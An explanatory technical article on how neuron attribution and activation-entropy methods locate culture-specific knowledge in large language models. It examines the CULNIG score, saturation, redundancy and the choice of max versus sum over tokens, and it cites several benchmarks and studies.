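# Locating culture-specific knowledge in large language models through neuron attribution: what the method measures and where it misleads

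## Neurons in a language model and what is tested as cultural knowledge

Large language models can answer many questions about everyday life in particular countries, such as what people eat on birthdays or when children start school. In 2025 several research groups tried to find out which of a model's neurons those answers depend on. Neurons are the small numerical units that make up most of a model. The usual procedure is to score every neuron for how closely it seems tied to correct answers about a country, then switch off the highest-scoring ones and see whether the answers go wrong.

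BLEnD, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on everyday life around the world, includes the question "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?", with cookie, egg, fruit and jelly as the options. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) prints it as a sample of its test material. Suppose Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with about 12 billion parameters, picks the right answer. In doing so, it computes a value for each of roughly 1.1 million neurons, most of which presumably have nothing to do with what British preschoolers eat. Neuron attribution tries to identify the ones that contributed to the answer.

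### What a neuron is

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The model's layers, 48 of them in Gemma-3-12B, update that vector in turn. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the running vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention module, and $f$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention brings in information from other tokens. Information about "UK" or "snack" can reach the last position, where the model has to produce a letter, only through attention. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

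Most recent models use a gated MLP, which has three weight matrices. The gate projection and the up projection each turn the incoming vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, 15,360 per layer in Gemma-3-12B. The model passes the gate numbers through a nonlinear function $\phi$ and multiplies them, entry by entry, by the up numbers. The down projection then brings the result back to the size of the running vector. Written out neuron by neuron, that is

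$$f = \sum_k m_k v_k, \qquad m_k = \phi(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x)$$

where $g_k$ and $u_k$ are the $k$-th rows of the gate and up matrices and $v_k$ is the $k$-th column of the down matrix. Training fixes $v_k$ once and for all, and only the activation $m_k$ changes with the input. So an MLP neuron is a number times a fixed vector. It can add more or less of $v_k$ to the running total, or subtract some, and that is all it can do directly. Indirectly it can do a good deal more, since every later layer takes the new total as its input.

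Yamamoto and colleagues identify each MLP neuron with its gate value, because the gate and up values share one output vector and the gate controls whether any signal passes through. Gemma-3-12B has 15,360 MLP neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 737,280 in total. They also count each dimension of the attention query, key and value vectors as a neuron, which adds 393,216 and brings the total to about 1.13 million.

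An attention module compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens before it to set how much to take from each, then mixes their value vectors in those proportions. Among attention neurons, a value dimension has a fixed output vector, as an MLP neuron does, but query and key dimensions have none and can only change the proportions.

Masking a neuron (many papers call this ablation) means setting it to zero while the model runs, without changing the weights. Masking a gate neuron removes the whole term $m_k v_k$ from the sum, because the usual choices of $\phi$ give zero at zero. Masking a query dimension redirects attention instead of deleting a single contribution. The experimenter can mask one neuron or ten thousand, ask the model the same questions again, and then lift the mask.

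### The MLP as a memory

The idea that neurons like these could store a fact about British snacks comes mostly from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* proposed that each MLP neuron works like an entry in a lookup table. The key is the row of weights that computes the neuron's activation, and it matches certain inputs. The value is a fixed output vector, which the layer adds to its output when the key matches. The model in the paper had no gate, so each neuron had a single key. In a gated MLP, the gate and up rows together act as the key.

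To test the keys, they drew 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 stretches of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in those texts and found at least one for every neuron. Some patterns were trivial, such as a neuron in the first layer that responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns based on topic were more common in the upper layers, where one neuron responded to text about television shows.

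The evidence on the values, the neurons' output vectors, is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each vector into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed in the example that activated the neuron most strongly. In the lower ten layers, the words almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is thousands of times the chance rate but still means that nearly all the neurons had no match.

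In the study that popularized the memory interpretation, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a typical neuron did not stand for a single thing, such as a snack. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, their combined top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron, so predictions mostly came from many neurons at once. The memory interpretation is still used, though with some caution. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

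### What counts as cultural knowledge

Neuron studies define cultural knowledge by the tests they use. In practice, a model has cultural knowledge of a country to the extent that it correctly answers questions that name the country and whose answers depend on which country is named. Yamamoto and colleagues also include the ability to capture how values differ between cultural backgrounds. In these studies, "culture" means a country, or occasionally a region, which is convenient but crude.

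Yamamoto and colleagues use four benchmarks. BLEnD and CulturalBench test facts, NormAd tests etiquette, and WorldValuesBench tests values as people report them in a survey. The figures below come from their paper.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Countries or regions | Size | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Everyday facts | 16 | 306,000 multiple-choice and 15,000 short-answer items | 25% (multiple choice) |
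| CulturalBench | Cultural facts | 45 | 1,230 questions | 25% |
| NormAd | Etiquette and norms | 75 | 2,630 stories | 33% |
| WorldValuesBench | Survey values | About 64 | 260 items per survey participant | 50 out of 100 |

BLEnD matters most here because CULNIG, Yamamoto and colleagues' method, uses it to select neurons. Its 306,000 multiple-choice items come from only 500 questions, repeated for different countries and with different sets of options. The questions cover six topics: food, sport, work life, education, family, and holidays and leisure. The 16 places covered include two regions, Assam and West Java. In an example from *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a template about the most popular sports team "in your country" becomes a question about the US, with its own set of accepted answers.

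The multiple-choice questions are in English. According to *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), a paper on one team's entry in a competition built on BLEnD, the four options represent the perspectives of different countries or regions. This is a good design because a wrong option is often the right answer somewhere else, so a general idea of what small children eat is little help with the snack question. The short-answer questions come in 13 languages and have no options. Yamamoto and colleagues accept a response to these if it contains any of the answers that human annotators gave, so a model can improve its chances by naming several snacks.

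BLEnD is no longer hard for the strongest systems. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) reports that the two best entries in one track of the competition scored about 98 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the organisers ran for comparison, got 97 percent on the British questions and 77 percent on those for Amharic-speaking Ethiopia. Neuron studies need models whose internals can be inspected, and these tend to be smaller. The six that Yamamoto and colleagues examined answered between 58 and 66 percent of their multiple-choice test questions correctly, so they had a fair amount of knowledge to lose but also lacked a fair amount from the start.

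CulturalBench contains similar questions about more countries. One is which utensil Chinese people usually use every day. Chopsticks is the obvious answer, but a spoon isn't wrong either, and the benchmark allows for questions with several correct answers. In the harder version, a model judges each of the four options separately. Yamamoto and colleagues used the easier version, where it picks a single letter.

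In NormAd, the model reads a country's name and a short story about an everyday situation, then answers yes, no or neutral to whether a character's behaviour fits the social norms there. An invented example is a dinner guest in South Korea who starts eating before the oldest person at the table. Answering takes some knowledge of the custom and a judgement about whether the behaviour breaks it.

WorldValuesBench draws on the World Values Survey, which puts the same questionnaire to people in dozens of countries. One question is whether the respondent believes in God. The original task is to predict a participant's answer from demographic details. Yamamoto and colleagues simplify it: they tell the model to answer as a person from a given country, and they compare its reply with the most common answer there. The score for one question is

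$$1 - \frac{|a - p|}{\text{max distance}}$$

where $a$ is the country's most common answer, $p$ is the model's prediction, and the maximum distance is the furthest any option lies from $a$. They average this over the questions and multiply by 100. If most people in a country answer 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model predicts 6, it is two steps off out of a possible seven and gets 0.71. Near misses earn most of the credit, and this is why guessing already scores about 50. The six models scored between 58 and 65 before any masking. That is not far above guessing, and it leaves little room for a drop.

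### Four meanings of "about a culture"

Suppose a researcher now points to one neuron in Gemma-3-12B and says that it is about British culture. That could mean any of four things:

1. The neuron responds to the culture. Its activation is higher on text or questions about the UK than on others.
2. The neuron contributes to the answer. On the snack question, its value raises the probability of the correct letter.
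3. The neuron is needed for the answer. With the neuron masked, the model gets the snack question wrong.
4. The neuron stores the knowledge. What British preschoolers eat is encoded in that neuron's own weights.

A neuron can have some of these four properties without having the others. It can be active at every mention of Britain and still add a vector that doesn't affect the choice between A, B, C and D. It can contribute to the right answer while other neurons contribute enough to produce that answer without it, so masking it doesn't change the answer. A neuron can also be needed without storing anything about snacks, for example because it helps carry the word "UK" to the last position or helps the model reply with a letter at all. Storage is the hardest of the four to establish, since a fact may be spread over hundreds of neurons that are each used for many other facts.

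Researchers often switch between these meanings. Ying and colleagues select as "key neurons" those whose activation passes a threshold while the model writes its response, citing as justification earlier work that treats more active neurons as more important. They also cite Geva and colleagues for the view that MLPs store factual knowledge. But passing a threshold shows only that a neuron responds. Inferring that the neuron is important requires an assumption, possibly a reasonable one. The patterns that Geva and colleagues found in a small model are also far from enough to show that a particular neuron stores a particular fact.

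CULNIG, which Yamamoto and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses activations and gradients to estimate how much each neuron adds to the probability of the correct BLEnD answer. It uses control prompts to exclude neurons that merely process the country's name or the question format. To test whether the remaining neurons are necessary, it masks either those that score high across all countries or those selected for a single one, and compares the model's results on cultural tests with its results on ordinary language tests.

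## The attribution score: estimating what a neuron adds to an answer

The most direct way to find out what a neuron adds to an answer is to mask it and see how far the probability of the right answer falls. For the snack question, that takes one ordinary run of Gemma-3-12B and one run with the neuron set to zero. But Yamamoto and colleagues score neurons on 12,701 BLEnD items, and masking each of the model's 1.13 million neurons in turn on every item would take about 14 billion runs. The attribution score estimates the drop that each masked run would produce, using much less computation.

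### From masking to a gradient

Take one neuron at one token of the prompt. Let $P(u)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $u$ at that token and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. If the neuron's actual value is $\bar u$, its effect on the answer is

$$P(\bar u) - P(0)$$

The ordinary run already gives $P(\bar u)$, so only $P(0)$ requires masking. To avoid that, Yamamoto and colleagues replace the curve $P$ with the straight line that touches it at $\bar u$, which is its first-order Taylor expansion:

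$$P(u) \approx P(\bar u) + P'(\bar u)\,(u - \bar u)$$

Setting $u = 0$ and rearranging gives

$$P(\bar u) - P(0) \approx \bar u \, P'(\bar u)$$

The right-hand side is the attribution score, which is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the answer's probability. The gradient is the rate at which the probability changes when the activation changes slightly. If the activation is 2 and the probability rises by 0.03 per unit of activation, the score is 0.06, so masking the neuron should lower the probability by about six percentage points. A neuron with a negative activation has a positive score if its gradient is also negative. A negative score means the neuron makes the right answer less likely, so masking it should raise the probability.

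Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train these models, makes gradients quick to compute. It starts from the probability of the answer, works backwards through the layers, and produces the gradient for every neuron at every token in a single pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both approaches in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, using one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons. On factual-recall prompts, intervening on each neuron separately took 53 seconds, and the gradient estimate took 0.28 seconds. Yamamoto and colleagues needed at most four hours per model to compute all their scores on one H100 graphics processor (two for the largest model).

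### From one token to a whole benchmark

The calculation so far gives a separate score for each neuron at each token of each question. The snack question runs to dozens of tokens once it includes the four options and the instructions on how to reply. For each neuron, Yamamoto and colleagues keep only the highest score at any token:

$$s_k(x, y) = \max_i \; n_{k,i}\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n_{k,i}}$$

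Here $n_{k,i}$ is the value of neuron $k$ at token $i$, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the correct answer. They then add up the results over all the questions in a dataset $D$, giving each question a weight equal to the model's probability for the correct answer:

$$s_k(D) = \sum_q P(y_q \mid x_q)\; s_k(x_q, y_q)$$

The method uses these weights because a model's computation is presumably more informative when the model is confident of the right answer. A question hardly counts if the model gives that answer a probability of 5 percent. Before ranking the neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues also subtract each neuron's score on control prompts that leave out the question.

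Only the score for a single token follows from the Taylor expansion. The maximum and the weights are design choices, and using the maximum matters a great deal.

### Saturation

The straight line approximates $P$ well only if $P$ is nearly straight between zero and the actual activation. Often it isn't, because a probability can't go above 1, so the curve has to flatten near 1.

Here is a made-up neuron for which the probability of the right answer is

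$$P(u) = \sigma(-1 + 1.5u), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With the neuron at zero, the probability is 0.27. The table gives the score and the true effect of masking for four different activations.

| Activation | Probability of the right answer | Gradient | Score | True effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.369 | 0.185 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
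| 2 | 0.88 | 0.157 | 0.315 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.72 |

The estimate is very close to the true effect up to an activation of 1, but only about half the true effect at 2. At 4, the neuron is responsible for nearly three quarters of the probability but scores only 0.04, because near the top of the curve a small change in its activation makes almost no difference to the probability. A ranking by score would put it well below the same neuron at an activation of 0.5, where it contributes less than a quarter as much. Yamamoto and colleagues' formula does not correct for this, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure in gradient estimates for the connections between a model's components.

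Saturation also interferes with the weighting by confidence. The probability of an answer is always a sigmoid (the function $\sigma$ above) of its log-odds $d$, so

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial n} = P(1-P)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial n}$$

Multiplying by the weight $P$ makes the factor $P^2(1-P)$, which peaks at 0.148 when $P$ is two thirds and falls to 0.0098 at $P = 0.99$. A neuron that adds the same small amount to the log-odds on two questions therefore gets about fifteen times as much credit for the one on which the model is two-thirds sure as for the one on which it is 99 percent sure. The weights suppress questions that the model gets wrong, but the model's most secure knowledge still counts for rather little in the final sum.

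This has a limited effect because the factor is the same for every neuron on any one question. It changes how much each question counts, but not how the neurons rank on that question.

### Integrated gradients and "knowledge neurons"

The usual remedy for saturation is a method called integrated gradients. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the actual activation, it averages the gradient over the whole way from zero:

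$$\bar u \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar u)\, d\alpha$$

For a single neuron, the score is exactly $P(\bar u) - P(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, the integral has to be approximated by a sum over a limited number of steps. With 20 steps, the made-up neuron at an activation of 4 scores about 0.70, while its true effect is 0.72.

Neuron attribution for factual knowledge began with this version of the score. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied it to BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each MLP neuron by its integrated gradient for the right answer, using 20 steps. They scored neurons only at the position of the blank, so they didn't need to combine scores from different tokens.

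A high score on one prompt could reflect grammar or wording as easily as the fact. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" therefore used several prompts for each fact, about nine on average. For each prompt, it kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. It then kept only those that appeared on most of the fact's prompts, adjusting the required share of prompts so that an average of two to five neurons remained per fact. Across 27,738 facts, the average was 4.13. The paper called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons.

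Masking a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues picked about the same number of neurons by activation, without the gradient. Masking those lowered the probability by 1.5 percent. The activation method also tended to pick the same neurons for different facts. Two facts with different relations (a capital and a birthplace, say) shared 1.92 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for the gradient method. This is good evidence that a neuron can be very active without contributing to the answer, and that the gradient helps to tell the difference. Other researchers have disputed the separate claim that knowledge neurons store the facts.

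CULNIG's score comes from work on social bias. In *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023) looked for the neurons behind answers that rest on stereotypes. In one of their examples, a model must say which group of people uses drugs, given a context that doesn't settle the question. The right answer is "can't answer", but the model may well reply "poor people". They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the biased answer's probability, an attribution method from 2016 that researchers usually apply to inputs such as pixels. They then subtracted the neuron's score for the right answer, with negative values set to zero. Finally, they took the maximum over tokens and summed over examples, weighting each example by the probability of the biased answer.

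Yang and colleagues needed only about twenty examples to compute the scores, and removing a few neurons, sometimes only three, made the models less biased. On questions about socioeconomic status, the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, a Google model with 780 million parameters, rose from 67 to 85 percent. Yang and colleagues present the maximum only as a way to reduce many token scores to one. Yamamoto and colleagues kept the structure but replaced the biased answer with the correct one, so the weight now measured the model's confidence in a fact instead of how strongly it leaned towards a stereotype.

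Both versions are still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies the integrated-gradients score to the gate neurons of current models. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) takes the maximum over tokens, on the grounds that activations are local to a token.

Integrated gradients handle saturation much better, but CULNIG doesn't use them, probably in large part because of the computation they require. They give the exact effect of masking a neuron only if that neuron moves along its own path from zero while the others stay fixed, so a million neurons would need a million paths. Even for attention heads, which are far fewer, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the computation at about 25 days of processor time per task on a model with eight billion parameters. Researchers can instead move many components along one shared path,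 as in the variant that *Beyond Patching* describes, where the path runs between two input prompts. This takes only a few passes but no longer gives the exact effect of masking any single neuron.

### Redundancy

Integrated gradients don't help with a different problem, which is that two neurons can do the same job. Imagine that neurons $a$ and $b$ both have an activation of 1 and that

$$P = \sigma(-4 + 8a + 8b)$$

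With both neurons on, the right answer is almost certain. Masking either one lowers its probability by only 0.018, because the other is enough to produce the answer, but masking both lowers it by 0.98. Each neuron's attribution score is about 0.00005. Integrated gradients give each neuron 0.018, which correctly measures the effect of masking it alone but doesn't reveal the effect of masking both.

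A researcher who ranks neurons by score would therefore discard both neurons that the answer depends on. Moving them from zero together would fix this and give each neuron half the credit, 0.49, but the researcher would have to know in advance which neurons belong together.

Adding up the effects of masking individual neurons can also overstate their combined effect. If an answer depends on two neurons jointly, masking either one destroys it. Each then has as large an effect as the pair, and adding their effects counts the same loss twice. Neuron $a$, by contrast, adds a lot to the log-odds even though the model can produce the answer without it.

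Several neurons seem likely to carry the same cultural knowledge. Geva and colleagues found that predictions in their small model mostly came from many neurons at once, and a model's training data probably mentions British biscuits in many different contexts. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unrelated to the answer.

### How well the estimates match real interventions

Interpretability researchers use the same shortcut, usually called attribution patching, to study many other behaviours. In activation patching, they replace a component's value with its value on a contrasting prompt and measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient. CULNIG's score for one token is the special case in which the replacement value is zero, so tests of attribution patching are the best available guide to how far to trust the score.

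Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real interventions, mostly on attention heads, in models from 124 million to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. Errors were largest on factual recall, at 42 to 69 percent across all five models they tried, which is a concern for a method that looks for knowledge about countries.

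The errors can move a component far down the ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. The overall ranking was often reasonable, and the errors mattered most near the cutoff for keeping components.

Zhang and Wang also worked out where the error comes from. A more accurate approximation adds a term for the curvature of $P$:

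$$P(\bar u) - P(0) \approx \bar u\,P'(\bar u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar u^2\,P''(\bar u)$$

For the made-up neuron in the table, this raises the estimate at an activation of 2 from 0.315 to 0.67, close to the true 0.61. At an activation of 4 it gives only 0.16, so one correction isn't always enough. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes from the network downstream of the component and has almost no correlation with the curvature at the component itself. Checking whether a neuron is on a flat part of its own activation function therefore isn't enough to tell which scores to distrust.

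Gradient estimates are much more accurate for single MLP neurons than for attention heads. Zhang and colleagues intervened on every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B and compared the results with the uncorrected gradient estimates. The total error was between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of the total effect, and 1.8 percent on factual prompts. They define error differently from the study of attention heads, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. The estimates are probably more accurate here because one neuron out of many thousands barely changes the output, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance.

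The table above therefore seems to overstate the problem a little, since a real neuron that supplies nearly three quarters of an answer's probability by itself must be very rare. But the 1.8 percent may not apply directly to CULNIG. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between the scores that the model gives to two answers before it turns them into probabilities, and that difference doesn't level off at 1. They also replaced values with those from a similar prompt, which is probably a smaller change than setting them to zero.

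More important, they patched one neuron at a time, and they warn that accurate estimates for individual components don't guarantee anything about the effect of changing many of them together. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the log-odds of the right answer, raising them from −5 to 5. Each neuron's score is 0.000066, which is within 1 percent of the true effect of masking it, and the scores add up to 0.066. But masking all 1,000 neurons lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.993 to 0.007, a drop of 0.99, which is about fifteen times the sum of the scores.

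CULNIG masks about 8,000 neurons at once in Gemma-3-12B. Saturation of a single neuron is therefore probably a minor problem for the MLP neurons, and the serious problem is generalizing from single neurons to a large set.

About a quarter of the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues score in Gemma-3-12B are query or key dimensions, which can only redirect attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that gradient estimates miss the effect of changing attention that is already saturated. If a token receives 1 percent of the attention, its underlying attention score has to rise by about 4.6 before it gets a large share, and the gradient at the starting point gives little indication of the effect of such a rise. The attribution score of a query dimension may therefore poorly predict the effect of masking it.

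Other recent checks have had mixed results. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.72 between estimated and exact effects for a selection of attention heads. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance, in a model that controls robots. These are different models doing tasks other than answering BLEnD questions, but the results suggest that anyone who uses the estimate on a new model should first compare it with some real interventions on that model.

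### Maximum, mean and sum

When CULNIG masks a neuron, it sets the neuron to zero at every token of the prompt. The score that selects the neuron comes from one token only, whichever has the highest value. The two don't match, and the Taylor expansion indicates how they could. Extending it to the neuron's values at all $T$ tokens gives

$$P(\bar u_1, \dots, \bar u_T) - P(0, \dots, 0) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{T} \bar u_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial \bar u_i}$$

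The sum of a neuron's token scores is the first-order estimate of the effect of masking it at every token. The mean is that sum divided by the number of tokens in the prompt. The first-order approximation does not justify using the maximum.

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the maximum on Gemma-3-12B against two alternatives. One is the mean over tokens. The other multiplies the neuron's weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, and this is the sum in disguise. Each neuron they score is a product $n_i = w \cdot x_i$ of a row of weights $w$ and the incoming vector $x_i$, so

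$$w \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = \sum_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial n_i}\,(w \cdot x_i) = \sum_i n_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial n_i}$$

For each score, they ran the rest of the CULNIG procedure unchanged, masked the roughly 8,100 neurons it selected, and tested the model again. The BLEnD questions here cover topics that they did not use to select neurons, and CommonsenseQA tests general common sense.

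| Score used to select neurons | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 64.22 | 78.08 | 58.54 | 79.71 |
| Maximum over tokens | 37.93 | 62.00 | 52.02 | 75.10 |
| Mean over tokens | 59.50 | 75.75 | 58.59 | 79.20 |
| Weight times gradient (sum) | 56.54 | 75.06 | 58.86 | 79.71 |

The mean and the sum, which the theory favours, are far worse than the maximum at identifying neurons that matter. Masking the neurons with the highest maximum lowers performance on BLEnD by 26 points, compared with 5 for the mean and 8 for the sum. Masking the same number of random neurons lowers it by less than one point, so the mean and the sum are still useful, but they miss most of what the maximum finds.

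The mean and the sum would rank neurons identically on any single question, so the difference between them must arise when the scores are combined. Dividing by length gives shorter prompts more influence, and the control prompts are shorter than the questions. This may explain the difference, though numerical error could also contribute.

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the mean and the sum fail because they include every token. Most tokens in a prompt carry no cultural information, and the maximum picks out the ones that do. They also report that the maximum separates neurons much more sharply, with 729 neurons scoring at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 6 for the mean and 15 for the sum.

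This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A token at which the neuron's score is zero adds nothing to the sum, and dividing by the number of tokens shrinks every neuron's score on that question by the same proportion. Irrelevant tokens therefore distort the ranking only if they contribute noise, or negative scores that cancel the positive ones. Suppose a neuron scores 0.04 at the token "UK" and −0.0005 at each of 80 other tokens. Its maximum is 0.04 and its sum is zero. If the small negative scores were accurate and their effects simply added up, masking the neuron throughout the prompt would leave the probability unchanged, so a sum of zero would be correct.

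The masking results suggest that part of this reasoning is wrong. The small scores at irrelevant tokens may be mostly error, and adding up dozens of them may obscure the one informative score. It is also possible that masking a neuron everywhere, along with thousands of others, is too large a change for a linear approximation to predict.

Another possibility is that the maximum selects neurons that did not supply the knowledge behind the model's answers, but whose masking disrupts those answers anyway. The maximum ignores a neuron's negative scores at other tokens, so a neuron that scores 0.05 at one token and −0.05 at another gets 0.05, although on balance it may not help at all. Masking thousands of such neurons could cause the disruption. The drop of almost five points on CommonsenseQA, where the other two scores lead to almost no loss, partly fits this explanation. It can hardly be the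 whole explanation, since the drop on BLEnD is nearly six times as large. Ranking neurons by their largest absolute score would help test it, but the comparison includes only the three scores in the table, on one model.

The Taylor argument justifies reading a single token's score as a rough estimate of the effect of masking the neuron at that token. It doesn't justify reading the final CULNIG score as the loss to expect when the neuron is masked throughout the prompt. The sum comes closest to that quantity in theory, but it is worse at finding the neurons whose removal hurts performance. The final score is better understood as a way of choosing candidates. Its main support is that masking the whole chosen set does a lot of damage on cultural questions, which leaves open how accurate the score of any one neuron is. Checking this would take fairly little compute. Zhang and colleagues made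 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, taking one or two seconds per prompt.

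## Firing more for one culture: selection by activation

The attribution score starts from a question and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the right answer. Activation-based selection needs only text about several cultures, not questions. The researcher runs the text through the model, counts how often each neuron fires on each culture's text, and keeps the neurons that fire much more often for one culture than for the rest. This takes little compute because it requires only ordinary runs of the model, without gradients. But it directly supports only the weakest of the four claims, that a neuron responds to a culture.

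### Entropy across languages

The method was first a way of finding neurons for languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several open models. They counted an MLP neuron as active at a token if its gate value, after the nonlinearity, was above zero. The activation probability of neuron $j$ for language $k$ is the share of that language's tokens at which the neuron is active:

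$$p_j^k = \Pr(\text{neuron } j \text{ is active} \mid \text{text in language } k)$$

They then divided each neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

$$\text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \log \tilde p_j^k, \qquad \tilde p_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{k'} p_j^{k'}}$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages and highest when the neuron fires equally often in all of them. Here are four made-up neurons and three languages, using natural logarithms:

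| Neuron | Danish | German | English | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Unselective | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Selective but rare | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.63 |
| Shared by two languages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

For the selective neuron, the normalized probabilities are 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The rare neuron has the same entropy, although it fires on fewer than one in a hundred Danish tokens, because dividing by the sum removes information about how often a neuron fires overall. Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold. They kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned a neuron to a language only if its activation probability for that language was above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. For Llama-2-70B, the largest model they studied, that meant firing on at least 51.5 percent of the language's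 tokens.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same measure but calls the neurons "language-associated", which is more accurate.

Counting also ignores how strongly a neuron fires, so a gate value of 0.01 counts the same as a gate value of 10. The up value that multiplies the gate value can be close to zero or negative, so a neuron that fires may add almost nothing or push in the opposite direction. Yamamoto and colleagues object that the method treats negative activations as not firing, even though they carry information.

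The method nevertheless works quite well for languages. Tang and colleagues masked each language's neurons and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. (A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they masked. They also had GPT-4 grade Llama-2-70B's answers to everyday questions from 1 to 10. Masking the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while masking random neurons lowered it to 4.18. In one example with the Chinese neurons masked, the model answered a question written in simplified Chinese with a mixture of traditional characters and English.

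Some effects spilled over between related languages. Masking the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, and about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, probably because the two languages share characters. Raising the activations of the selected neurons increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40 to 99 percent.

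### Subtracting language from culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the same calculation to cultures. They replaced each language's Wikipedia text with a corpus about a culture and called the result CAPE (culture activation probability entropy). As before, they took the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

A neuron that fires on German cultural text might simply be a neuron for German. To deal with this, they ran LAPE on Wikipedia as well and removed the language neurons from the culture neurons:

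$$\text{pure}_m = C_m \setminus L_k$$

Here $C_m$ is the set of neurons for culture $m$, and $L_k$ is the set for the corresponding language. They called the neurons in $C_m$ that are not in $L_k$ "pure culture neurons".

The cultural text came from MUREL, a corpus they assembled from 69 existing datasets. It has 85.2 million tokens for six cultures, which they label by language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It includes proverbs, idioms, poetry, fairy tales, slang, dialect, lists of social norms, and statements based on the World Values Survey. For each culture, they used 10 million tokens to select neurons and a separate 100,000 to test them.

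They studied four models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons were pure. (The Qwen results probably cover only part of the model. The paper gives it 100,352 neurons, which is its number of layers times the length of its running vector, but its MLPs contain about 530,000.)

Masking a culture's neurons raised perplexity on that culture's text and had little effect on text from other cultures. Masking the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure neurons accounted for about 76 percent of the increase from masking all of the culture neurons. Namazifard and Galke conclude that much of a model's cultural knowledge is stored in neurons that are largely independent of language.

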